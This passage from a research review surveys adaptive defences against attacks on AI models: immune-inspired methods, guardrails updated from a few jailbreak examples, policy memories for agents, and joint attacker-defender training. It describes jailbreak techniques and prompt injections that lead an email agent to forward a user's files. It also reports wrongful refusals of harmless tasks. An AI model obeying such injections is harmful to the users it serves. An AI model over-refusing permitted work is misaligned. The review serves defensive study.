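Both methods can detect an attack that nobody has seen before, but neither improves with experience. They imitate the thymus but have no equivalent of the immune system's memory cells. Their detectors are built from the protected files or from normal behaviour, so they keep nothing from one attack that would help against the next.

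IBM's system was closer to immune memory. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart, 1995) describes a prototype that identified a new virus, analysed it automatically and used the result to find and remove every copy. IBM's developers later said that the analysis typically took less than five minutes. The system showed fast ordinary adaptation and good retention, but each analysis dealt with one virus and need not help against a different one.

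The approach did not live up to its early promise. Somayaji, a co-author of *Computer Immunology*, judged in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis* (2007) that biological metaphors had been more useful for describing malicious software than for building defences. *Computer Immunology* had already acknowledged that the comparison left out many of the immune system's complexities, and that an immune system never has to keep a secret.

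### RAILS: evolving an answer for each image

Small changes to an image's pixels can make an AI model misclassify it. *RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence against such images that imitates affinity maturation. For each new image, the defence finds the most similar training images in every category. It then makes altered copies, combines them, and favours those that most resemble the new image. After several generations, the 5% that match best vote on the new image's category. These correspond to plasma cells. The defence can also save the top 25% as memory.

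On a standard set of small photographs, RAILS classified 52% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for an earlier defence that only looked up similar training images. On unaltered images it did worse, at 82% against 87%. In these tests RAILS processed each image separately and used no saved memory, so the improvement is not evidence of accumulated learning.

Wang and colleagues tested memory once, on handwritten digits. They added 3,000 saved examples to the training data, an increase of 5%, and then attacked 1,000 other digits. Accuracy on the attacked digits rose from 68.3% to 70.6%, and accuracy on unaltered digits did not change. The gain was small, and the test does not show whether more rounds of learning after the first would increase it.

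Two other experiments had less encouraging results. When the team gave RAILS a picture of a deer but started its search with candidates chosen for a picture of a cat, it never found the right answer, a failure that resembles imprinting. An attacker who knows how a defence's memories are selected can also target the selection. An attack designed to disrupt the step that picks similar images reduced accuracy to 45.5%, compared with 52% under the standard attack of the same strength.

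### Test-Time Immunization: retraining during the attack

*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, TIM, that retrains an AI model while people are using it. After each answer, a small detector uses the model's internal state to classify the answer as harmful or not. If the answer is harmful, TIM stores the request with a refusal and immediately trains the model's later layers on the stored pairs. It mixes in ordinary questions so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The first few attacks still succeed, much as a first infection makes a person ill.

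The researchers sent each model equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless requests. Among the jailbreaks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench hide a harmful request in an image, I-FSJ fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and GCG adds a string of characters found by automated search. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer did not begin with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry".

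| Attack | Success without TIM | Success with TIM | Success with TIM, second half of test | Harmless requests refused, without and with TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 100% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% and 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 99.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.2% and 2.3% |
| I-FSJ | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0% | 5.5% and 0.6% |
| GCG | 21.5% | 7.7% | not reported | 0.2% and 2.7% |

The figures for the image attacks come from LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and the others from Llama 2 7B, both small models by current standards. TIM needed fewer than ten examples to learn to stop FigStep. This is ordinary adaptation, though very quick, and it caused few extra refusals in most of these tests.

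Transfer depended on which attacks the model was trained on. A model trained only on MM-SafetyBench blocked every FigStep attack, but 84.3% of MM-SafetyBench attacks still worked on a model trained only on FigStep. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of MM-SafetyBench's images.

In another test, TIM kept learning while the attacks changed from FigStep to MM-SafetyBench and back. The attack success rates were 1.4%, then 6.6%, then 0%, so the model had not forgotten FigStep. Because TIM keeps training on its old examples, this tested retention with constant review, and only over one short sequence of attacks.

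The 6.6% is higher than the 1.0% in the table, where the model had not been trained on FigStep first. If adaptation had accumulated, the earlier training should have reduced the share of new attacks that got through. However, the two runs may have used different samples, and the figure for a larger model without the earlier training was 4.8%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the earlier training interfered with the later training, and no evidence that it helped.

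All four attacks had appeared in earlier papers, although TIM's detector had not trained on the disguised versions. It had trained on plain harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and AdvBench, another common collection, so the form of the MM-SafetyBench test was new to it but the content probably was not. No attacker changed tactics in response to what TIM had learned.

### MAAG: a memory of past jailbreaks

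*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes MAAG, a system that leaves the AI model unchanged and keeps its memory outside it. The memory holds a numerical record of the model's internal state for each past attack and each harmless prompt. When a new prompt arrives, MAAG finds the most similar records and checks whether the prompt is closer to the attacks or to the harmless prompts. One AI agent then drafts a response, and another judges whether answering or refusing was appropriate, taking the result of that check into account. They repeat this until the second agent approves the response, and MAAG adds selected results to its memory.

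Leng and colleagues tested MAAG on six kinds of jailbreak, with 850 prompts of each kind, against five models. The paper's summary gives a detection accuracy of 98%, but in the detailed results the average over the six attacks ranges from 70% for Llama 2 7B to 93% for Mistral 7B. The scores are also consistent with a test that contained only attacks, in which a detector that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Separate tests did include harmless prompts, and the researchers report almost no false alarms on one of these tests.

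To find out what each part contributed, they switched off the memory and the agents in turn. These are the shares of attacks detected for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4o mini running the agents:

| Attack | Memory alone | Agents alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (added string of characters) | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved prompts) | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| PAIR (one AI model rewrites prompts to fool another) | 72% | 57% | 76% |
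| DrAttack (request split into harmless-looking parts) | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Base64 (request in a text encoding) | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Zulu (request translated into Zulu) | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 71% | 70% |

Memory helped a lot against PAIR, but it made MAAG worse against DrAttack and Base64. The Base64 result looks like imprinting. The memory detected none of the Base64 attacks, and its wrong verdict apparently led the agents to let through some that they would have caught without it. On average, adding memory made almost no difference for this model, although Leng and colleagues conclude that every component is essential.

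They also measured detection after one, five and ten rounds of attacks. Detection improved when MAAG could update its memory and stayed flat otherwise. This is the paper's best evidence of accumulation, but the description does not make clear whether each round used new prompts. If prompts were repeated, MAAG may only have recognised them.

The paper calls some of its test attacks novel, but all six methods were already public. MAAG also detected about 85% of a separate set of jailbreaks taken from real use. Those prompts were new to MAAG, but their writers had not designed them to get past it. Neither MAAG nor TIM has faced the kind of attacker that a successful product would attract.

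### Where the comparison breaks down

Immune memory works partly because similar antigens bind to the same receptors. In Schnaack and Nourmohammad's model, the distance between two antigens is the same in both directions, but TIM transferred almost perfectly from one manipulation tactic to another but poorly in reverse. The model could explain this only if training on the harder attack had produced a broader memory. Engineers would have to test transfer between two tactics in both directions before relying on it.

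The body has limited room for memory cells, so those that remember one pathogen leave less room for the rest. A software company has less reason to discard old examples, because storage is cheap enough to keep every attack it has ever seen. But each additional pattern that its filter blocks may raise the false-positive rate by matching some harmless messages, so the filter can't act on all the stored examples equally.

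The biggest difference is that human attackers plan. Viruses change through random mutation, and the variants that escape immunity spread. A scammer can read about a filter, buy a copy and test messages on it until one gets through. The company defending against the scam learns nothing from these tests, because it never sees the messages that failed on the scammer's own copy. In the body, a failed infection can still leave immune memory behind.

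Practising on a copy of a filter helps a scammer especially when every customer has the same filter. Each person's immune system is different, and *Computer Immunology* recommended giving each site its own detectors for this reason. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a filter that misses 10% of scams. If the filters fail independently, a scam gets past about 100 of them. If they are identical, a scammer who owns a copy needs about ten attempts to find a scam that gets past all 1,000.

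However, identical filters can share a repair immediately, whereas each person must be infected or vaccinated to become immune. Companies could keep some of both advantages by sharing examples of new attacks and training different filters on them, but each company would then have to train and test its own repair before its customers were protected.

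## Experiments on updating a filter after a few examples

A guardrail can do well on published attacks and badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly judged 91.0% of the prompts from public test collections, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guardrails' training data.

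None of those guardrails were updated during the test. Since late 2024, several research groups have updated guardrails using a few examples of a new attack, then attacked them again.

### RapidResponseBench: one example of each attack

Peng and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, noted that outsiders had broken even the strongest defences for AI models within hours of their release. They therefore measured how well a defence recovers from an attack, rather than whether it can withstand every one. Their test, RapidResponseBench (November 2024), uses six kinds of jailbreak. In one, an AI model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The others hide the request inside a harmless-looking task, ask the target model to relax its rules, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, approach the subject gradually over a long conversation, or put the request into a code.

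The researchers applied each strategy to three sets of 100 harmful requests, with no request in more than one set. The first set supplied the examples to learn from. The second tested the same strategies on new requests. The third tested altered versions of the strategies, such as a different code or an extra layer of disguise. The guardrail, Meta's Llama Guard 2, screened prompts for the AI models GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

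To get enough training data, Peng and colleagues had another AI model write variants of each example. The model summarised the example's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that used the same strategy to ask for something else. It made about 1,000 attempts per strategy, and some failed. For instance, a prompt that should have asked how to build a bomb asked how to build an emergency warning device for a community. The researchers trained the guardrail on the results anyway, along with an equal number of harmless prompts.

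After being retrained on one example of each strategy, the guardrail cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions, averaged over the three models. These reductions are relative, so if 50 in every 100 attacks had worked before the update, about 0.2 in 100 of the same kind and 3.2 in 100 of the altered kind would work after it.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the team trained the guardrail on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on all the variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

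Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly when the guardrail's threshold was reset after training. But the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat before, so some of the good result may come from training on that collection. A bank would need to repeat the check on its own customers' messages.

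The 93.6% also depends on which alterations Peng and colleagues chose. They picked one or two for each strategy, whereas a real attacker would try many and keep whichever got through. The guardrail had already seen an example of each of the six strategies, so the figure doesn't measure how well it would handle a seventh. Because the guardrail learned all six at once, the experiment can't show whether learning the first five would have made the sixth easier to learn.

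RapidResponseBench also assumes that someone notices the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues add that quick repair is a poor safeguard if a single harmful answer can do great damage. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes a way to attack the repair process itself by slipping misleading examples into the training data.

### Retraining, rules and retrieval

A defence can store what it learned from an attack in a classifier's weights, in a written rule, or in a library of past cases that it checks when a new prompt arrives. Peng and colleagues compared all three on the same attacks.

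Retraining the guardrail worked best on both the same and the altered strategies. For the rules, an AI model wrote text patterns that matched the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts, and the system blocked anything that fitted a pattern. After one example of each strategy, the rules cut the success rate of attacks using the same strategies more than fifteenfold. They did much worse on altered versions, as expected of a method that looks for particular wording. For retrieval, the system showed the guardrail the five stored attacks most similar to each new prompt before it decided. Retrieval was less effective than retraining, but it lost less of its effectiveness than the rules did when the strategies were altered.

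But retraining does not guarantee transfer to altered attacks. The team also trained a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, and its performance on altered attacks dropped about as noticeably as the rules' did. What a classifier can represent seems to matter as much as whether engineers retrain it.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, argue for retrieval partly on the grounds that repeated retraining is expensive, can make a model forget what it learned earlier, and has to be done separately for every model a company uses. These objections apply less to Peng and colleagues' method, which retrains a fairly small guardrail and leaves the main model unchanged.

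Chen and colleagues' system starts with 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When engineers identify a new attack, they add examples of it with suitable refusals. For each prompt, the system finds the most similar stored requests and puts them, with their refusals, before the prompt to guide the model. For two of the three attacks tested, adding 8 to 16 examples to the 50,000 was enough for the search to find them almost every time.

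The team compared this with a fixed set of refusal examples that stayed the same for every prompt. The figures are average attack success rates for three small models, after the team had added 100 examples of each attack to the library:

| Kind of attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into another language | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Asking the model to relax its rules | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
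| Hiding the request inside another task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval was better each time, but a fifth of the attacks in the second row still worked. Unlike retraining, it also adds processing time and memory use whenever the model runs. On one standard test, total processing time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and memory use almost doubled. The models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, but those tests contain nothing that resembles an attack, so they would not reveal whether a model had started to mistake harmless text for attacks.

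A library that holds only attacks is especially likely to cause wrongful refusals, because a harmless request can easily resemble an attack. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores each attack together with its exceptions. For example, an entry on requests for weapons covers fictional stories that ask for working details, but allows discussions of safety procedures that use the same vocabulary. When the team switched off learning from such pairs, wrongful refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm, a set of tasks for AI models that use software tools.

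Choi and colleagues also report that Membrane balanced blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests better than three trained guardrails did on all six jailbreaks they tried. But those guardrails had received no new examples, so the result shows that updating helps but not whether retrieval works better than retraining.

### AdaptiveGuard: learning from anything unusual

In RapidResponseBench, people supply the defence with examples. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to automate that step in *AdaptiveGuard*. They developed the system with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose AI assistant answers Australian drivers' questions about invoices and payments.

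AdaptiveGuard represents each prompt as a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together. It measures how far a new prompt is from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt in its training data. If the smaller of these distances is greater than it was for 99% of the training prompts, the system flags the prompt as a possible new attack. In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The researchers had prepared it with 17,176 other jailbreaks from a public collection, so it already had examples of unusual prompts.

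Each flagged prompt triggers a small update. The system uses a common technique called *LoRA*, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. The underlying model is GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and an update takes 0.6 seconds.

Yang and colleagues updated two filters, AdaptiveGuard and Llama Guard 3, on ten kinds of jailbreak, one example at a time. They tested each new version on 50 other prompts of the same kind. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), and Llama Guard 3 after a median of four. Attacks that wrapped a request in a role-play template were the quickest to learn. Requests in Base64 or Zulu took longer, and detection often levelled off at a lower rate.

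To check for forgetting, the team tested each version on the 954 ordinary prompts (640 unsafe and 314 safe). The F1 score stayed within 0.4 points of its original level of about 85%. When they retrained all the weights instead, the score was 80%, which supports the lighter method.

But F1 is a weak check here. If Yang and colleagues calculated it in the usual way for unsafe prompts, a filter that blocked all 954 prompts would also score 80%, because two thirds of them were unsafe. They do not report the false-positive rate separately. The ordinary prompts were all in plain language, and every prompt used for the updates was an attack, so AdaptiveGuard could have reached its results by learning that anything unusual is unsafe, a rule that would be easy to learn from two examples. It might then block a driver's question about an invoice because it was written in Zulu, and this test would not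 reveal that.

The median of two updates per attack measures only how the system adapts to one kind of attack at a time, because the researchers reset it before each new kind. In a separate run, they trained one copy on all ten attacks in sequence, and it detected every test prompt. When they stopped each round of training as soon as detection reached 95%, average detection was 98%, with 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu.

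Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that AdaptiveGuard remembers earlier attacks. However, they describe testing the system on each attack just after it had learned that attack, not retesting it on the first attack after it had learned the tenth. Counting the updates could also have shown whether learning earlier attacks helped the system learn later ones. For example, it would have helped if the system needed 30 updates to learn the Zulu attack from a fresh start but only 10 after learning nine other attacks. The published results for the sequence give only detection rates.

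### Self-Evolving Defense: turning failures into policies

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, combine written rules with retrieval. Their system protects AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and it changes the agent's instructions without retraining anything. It learns in four steps:

1. **Judge.** After the agent finishes a task, a second copy of the same model reads the full record, including the agent's actions and what its tools returned. If the agent did something harmful, the judge describes what went wrong and points to the evidence.
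2. **Policy writer.** The model turns that diagnosis into at most three short policies. Each states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
3. **Policy tree.** The system compares each new policy with those it already has. It can merge the new policy with an existing one, file it under a more general policy, or start a new branch. General policies also apply in their own right, so they may catch a variant that none of the specific ones describe.
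4. **Retrieval.** When the next task arrives, the system picks the three policies that best match it, with no more than two from the same branch. It adds these and the general policies above them to the agent's instructions.

One policy came from a role-play attack that had produced false claims about election fraud. Under this policy, the agent should refuse if a user invents a character without restrictions and then asks for harmful material, but carry on with any harmless task within the role-play. The system retrieved this policy 303 times and counted 289 of those uses as successes. The HarmBench library held only 12 policies, drawn from 17 recorded failures.

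Le and colleagues tested the system against two adaptive attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming. Both are programs that question the defended agent, study its answers and revise their prompts, up to a fixed number of attempts. The team compared the system with four defences that do not learn during the test. One was Llama Guard 3. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench for three openly available models:

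| Model | Attacker | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Best of the four fixed defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
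| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are striking because Llama Guard 3 made almost no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo there. The other two models resisted better to begin with, and the system's advantage over the best fixed defence was mostly small. Against AutoDAN-Turbo on Kimi K3, it was fewer than 6 of 320 requests. All three models end up between 7% and 18%, so the system seems to help weak models more than strong ones.

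The judge's own ability does not explain the gains. GuardAgent, one of the fixed defences, used the same model to check each action against a set of safety rules. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it still let through 87.8% of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks and 47.4% of X-Teaming's.

To see which parts mattered, the team built the memory up in stages on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the agent receives | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
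|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Records of past attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Separate policies written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Policies organised in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the raw records, but rewriting them as general policies helped further. Similarly, in RapidResponseBench, lessons tied closely to an attack's wording transferred less well than more general ones.

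In another test, Le and colleagues came closer to measuring accumulation. They ran X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 and stopped all learning after the first 100 requests. Over the whole run, 13.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 23.4% without a defence and 9.4% when learning continued. The early lessons therefore continued to protect the agent and accounted for about 10 of the 14 percentage points of improvement. However, the test covered only further requests from the same collection, made by the same attacker.

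Successful attacks also took more rounds when the defence was in place. In a run of 100 requests against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98 times without a defence and needed a median of 3 rounds. Against the learning defence, it succeeded 10 times and needed a median of 11.5 rounds. Several of those 10 successes came at the start, while the defence's memory was still empty.

The policies made the agent slightly worse at harmless tasks. With a finished set of policies, its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it refused 5.1% of them instead of none. When the system kept learning during those tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. The judge had misclassified some legitimate tasks as harmful, and the system turned those errors into policies that blocked similar tasks.

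Le and colleagues also ran tests on prompt injection and insecure programming. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, the attacks' success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 49.0% to 0.42%. But the system started each benchmark with an empty memory, so it learned to resist each kind of attack separately. The researchers didn't test whether policies written after jailbreaks would have helped against the first prompt injections.

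### From close variants to unrelated attacks

There is fairly strong evidence that a modest number of examples greatly reduces the success of close variants of an attack. Four research groups found this using different models and different ways of storing what was learned. In RapidResponseBench, one example was enough when supplemented with generated variants, and most of the benefit remained when the attack changed moderately.

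There is much less evidence about unrelated attacks, and it is mixed. Chen and colleagues gave models refusal examples from one kind of jailbreak, which hides a request inside another task, and tested them on another kind, which asks the model to relax its rules. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time. It succeeded about 41% of the time when the models were given general refusal examples unrelated to either jailbreak. The jailbreak-specific examples therefore helped no more than general ones, at least for this pair.

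*Membrane* contains a more thorough test. Choi and colleagues left out one of six jailbreaks, filled the memory with examples of the other five, and attacked with the sixth. They scored the system before and after it learned from the new attack, and repeated this for each jailbreak. The score is a form of F1 that gives zero to a filter that blocks everything.

They do not compare these results directly with an empty memory, which is the comparison that accumulated adaptation requires. A rough estimate is possible, because they do report how much the average score rose as they filled an empty memory in another experiment. The other figures here are averages over the six jailbreaks:

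| Test | Empty memory (estimate) | Memory of the other five attacks | After learning from the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | about 60 | 85 | 91 |
| AgentHarm | about 70 | 69 | 82 |

On HarmBench, most of the protection against the new attack appears to have come from earlier experience with other attacks. On AgentHarm, that experience seems to have added little or nothing, and the system improved only after exposure to the new attack. The estimates are approximate, partly because the earlier experiment also included undisguised requests, but the difference between the two rows is large.

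Choi and colleagues also trained the memory on a single jailbreak and tested it on each of the others. They report that it kept 87% of its score on HarmBench and 88% on AgentHarm. Despite the similar percentages, transfer was better on HarmBench, where the score of 80.8 was well above what an empty memory would have achieved. The AgentHarm score of 69.5 was about the same as an empty memory's.

Learning from the new attack also increased wrongful refusals in 11 of the 12 cases. In the worst case, on AgentHarm, they rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, while the success rate of persuasion-based attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%.

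The attack left out of the memory sometimes resembled one that was still there. In two of the six jailbreaks, an AI model repeatedly refines a prompt, so leaving out one still left a similar attack in the memory. Membrane also sorts attacks into a fixed list of strategies, which its designers justify with research suggesting that new jailbreaks mostly recombine a limited set of tricks. If that is right, a defence that has learned the tricks should find each new combination easier, and the HarmBench result is to be expected. But the result may not last if attackers can keep inventing tricks that are not on the list. Le and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their system, which may have no suitable policy to retrieve when an attack differs greatly from past failures.

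These experiments also vary the form of the attacks far more than their content. The training and test requests usually come from the same collection, so their subjects are broadly similar even when no request appears twice. The results are therefore little help in judging how an updated filter would handle harmful requests on new subjects. According to Ming and colleagues, such requests are one of the two kinds of threat that most often get past Sangfor's guardrail.

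## Experiments that train attacker and defender together

Every update in the previous experiments began with existing attacks, but in joint training an AI attacker generates new ones. The attacker looks for a way past the current defence, the defence trains on the attacks that succeed, and the attacker then has to find others. A defence may therefore learn to resist a tactic before any outsider has used it. Researchers can also measure accumulated adaptation directly by saving a copy of both sides after every round.

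### The training loop

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For an assistant that reads a user's email, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the assistant forward the user's tax documents, and writes an instruction to hide in an email.
2. The defender reads that email while working on the user's real request, such as a summary of the inbox.
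3. A judge, often a third AI model, decides whether the attack worked and whether the defender did what the user wanted.
4. The attacker scores if the attack worked. The defender scores if it resisted and also did its task. Both train on their scores, either together or in turn.

A defender scored only for resisting attacks could score well by doing nothing. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents to resist prompt injections and scores each step for both resistance and progress on the user's task. An agent gains 2 points for refusing the injected instruction and loses 8 for obeying it. It gains another 1.2 points if the step advances the task and loses 2.5 if the step is wasted. An agent that refuses and makes progress therefore gets 3.2 points, while one that refuses but wastes the step gets −0.5. When the team removed the progress score, the share of attacked tasks that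 the agent completed safely fell from 83% to 49%.

Harmless requests serve the same purpose in training against jailbreaks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests, and also scores when the defender refuses a harmless one. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaving harmless requests out of training. Its guardrail accepted 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but only 59% when trained without disguised harmless requests and 25% when trained without any harmless requests. In both cases the guardrail also caught more attacks, as a filter with a lower threshold would.

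Liu and colleagues prove that a defender would be safe if this game reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its result by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a plain refusal scores 0, a harmful answer scores less than 0, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt still led to a harmful answer, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time, which would push the average below 0. No such prompt can therefore exist at equilibrium. The proof covers only harm that the judge detects, and real training may never reach an equilibrium.

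### Every attacker against every defender

During joint training, the success rate of the current attacker against the current defender is hard to interpret. A level rate could mean Red Queen dynamics or no learning at all, and a falling rate could mean that the attacker has got worse. Testers can find out by setting every saved attacker against every saved defender. In this invented example, Defender 2 has trained against Attacker 1, and Defender 3 has trained against Attackers 1 and 2:

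| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Attacker 3 | 65% | 48% | 30% |

As in the earlier Red Queen example, each attacker's success rate against the defender with the same number stays level, here at 30%, although both sides improve. The 5% in the top right corner measures retention. If Defender 3 had forgotten how to stop Attacker 1 while learning to stop Attacker 2, that figure might be back at 30% or higher.

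The bottom row measures accumulated adaptation. Attacker 3 succeeds 65% of the time against Defender 1 and 48% of the time against Defender 2, though neither has trained against it. The 17-point difference is the protection Defender 2 carried over from its earlier training. The comparison is fair only if both defenders wrongly refuse the same number of harmless requests.

Qi and colleagues made a table of this kind with seven versions of each side. Their attacker draws on a growing collection of jailbreak strategies, which it combines and adjusts after each failure. The version with 150 strategies got 84% of harmful requests past the earliest guardrail. Later guardrails resisted the early attackers better, so they had kept what they learned.

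A table like this can't measure transfer to unrelated tactics, because each attacker develops from the one before. Qi and colleagues therefore excluded some families of attack from the whole process and tested each guardrail on the same prompts from those families. The earliest guardrail let through 54% of them and the last one 26%. A guardrail trained only against the original 50 strategies still let through 49%, so the new strategies accounted for most of the improvement. The final guardrail also accepted at least as many harmless prompts as the model it started from, which suggests that it had not simply become stricter. This is good evidence that training against new strategies builds protection against other families of attack, although about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still worked.

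### Moving and frozen opponents

CODEL's attacker is a search program. It uses a language model to generate injections, tests them on the current defender and concentrates on approaches that have worked. It particularly favours injections that take effect several steps after the agent has read them.

Yang and colleagues chose this emphasis after rewriting 48 injections from AgentDojo. They kept the attacker's goal and the place of the injection the same, but made the instruction look like part of an ordinary workflow and put the harmful step later. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a guardrail. Both defences had apparently learned to recognise injections by how they usually look.

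The team then trained with both sides changing, and again with one side frozen:

| Set-up | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides change | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Only the defender changes | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Only the attacker changes | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The frozen attacker used AgentDojo's original injections. After three rounds the defender had little left to learn from them, and by the end it resisted them all. The defender trained against the moving attacker improved more slowly and less steadily, but in the final test on AgentDojo 4.2% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 9.7% against a defender trained against the frozen one.

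Against a frozen defender, the same search program more than doubled its success rate, so it was a capable attacker. The low final figure of 3.2% therefore reflects real improvement in the defence, at least against this kind of search. The trained agent also completed 78% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, up from 63% before training, so its resistance did not come from abandoning tasks.

Attacks from other researchers worked more often. They succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, two test suites that adapt their injections to the defence. The best competing defence on each suite allowed 18.9% and 17.5%, respectively. Both suites use AgentDojo's tasks, so the defender faced new attacks in a familiar setting.

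Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for jailbreaks, with a system called Self-RedTeam in which one model plays both roles. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers during training, but did worse on unfamiliar tests. Before training, 74% of the jailbreaks in a public collection called WildJailbreak worked on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and joint training reduced it to 37%. But on DAN, a collection of prompts that tell the model to ignore its rules, about 10% worked after either kind of training. The jointly trained model also accepted slightly fewer disguised harmless requests, 96.9% instead of 98.8%.

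DARWIN compares two kinds of fixed attacker with one that develops during training. A guardrail trained on a stored set of attacks from the final attacker caught 89.6% of harmful prompts, averaged over nine test collections. This rose to 92.5% when that attacker kept its 200 strategies but wrote new attacks against the current guardrail, and to 95.0% when the strategies also developed during training. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from aiming new attacks at the guardrail's current weaknesses, and half from letting the attacker's strategies develop.

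### When the attacker gets stuck

A defender can only learn from the attacks it encounters, and attackers tend to repeat whatever works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. When the two trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, because the defender kept learning to resist the common ones.

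Joint training does not always prevent this. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of ways to present a request, even though the defender was changing too. They suggest this explains why, after training, 24% of DAN's attacks worked on their best defender but only 4.7% of HarmBench's did. Two methods meant to keep the attacker's word choice varied did not solve the problem, because an attacker can change its words and still use the same trick.

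Training against a stronger attacker seemed to help the defender. When the team replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with one twice that size, the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender also accepted fewer of the collection's harmless requests (88.8%, down from 95.6%), so some of the improvement may come from extra caution.

An attacker can even get worse. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, tested this with MAGIC, an earlier joint-training system. They tried its attacker on four AI models that had played no part in its training:

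| MAGIC's attacker | Success against four outside models | Success against its own training partner |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| After 150 training steps | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| After 300 training steps | 14.3% | 3.8% |

All the figures in the last column come from the same finished defender, so the decline is due entirely to changes in the attacker. By the end of training, the attacker was less effective against MAGIC's defender than it had been before training, so the final 3.8% alone makes the defence look stronger than it is.

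MAGIC's defenders had performed well on many standard tests, which use fixed attacks or give the attacker less freedom to adapt, but a better attacker exposed their weakness. Qi and colleagues used DARWIN's attacker against three defenders that MAGIC's developers had released. With up to 60 tries per request, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests.

### How to measure forgetting

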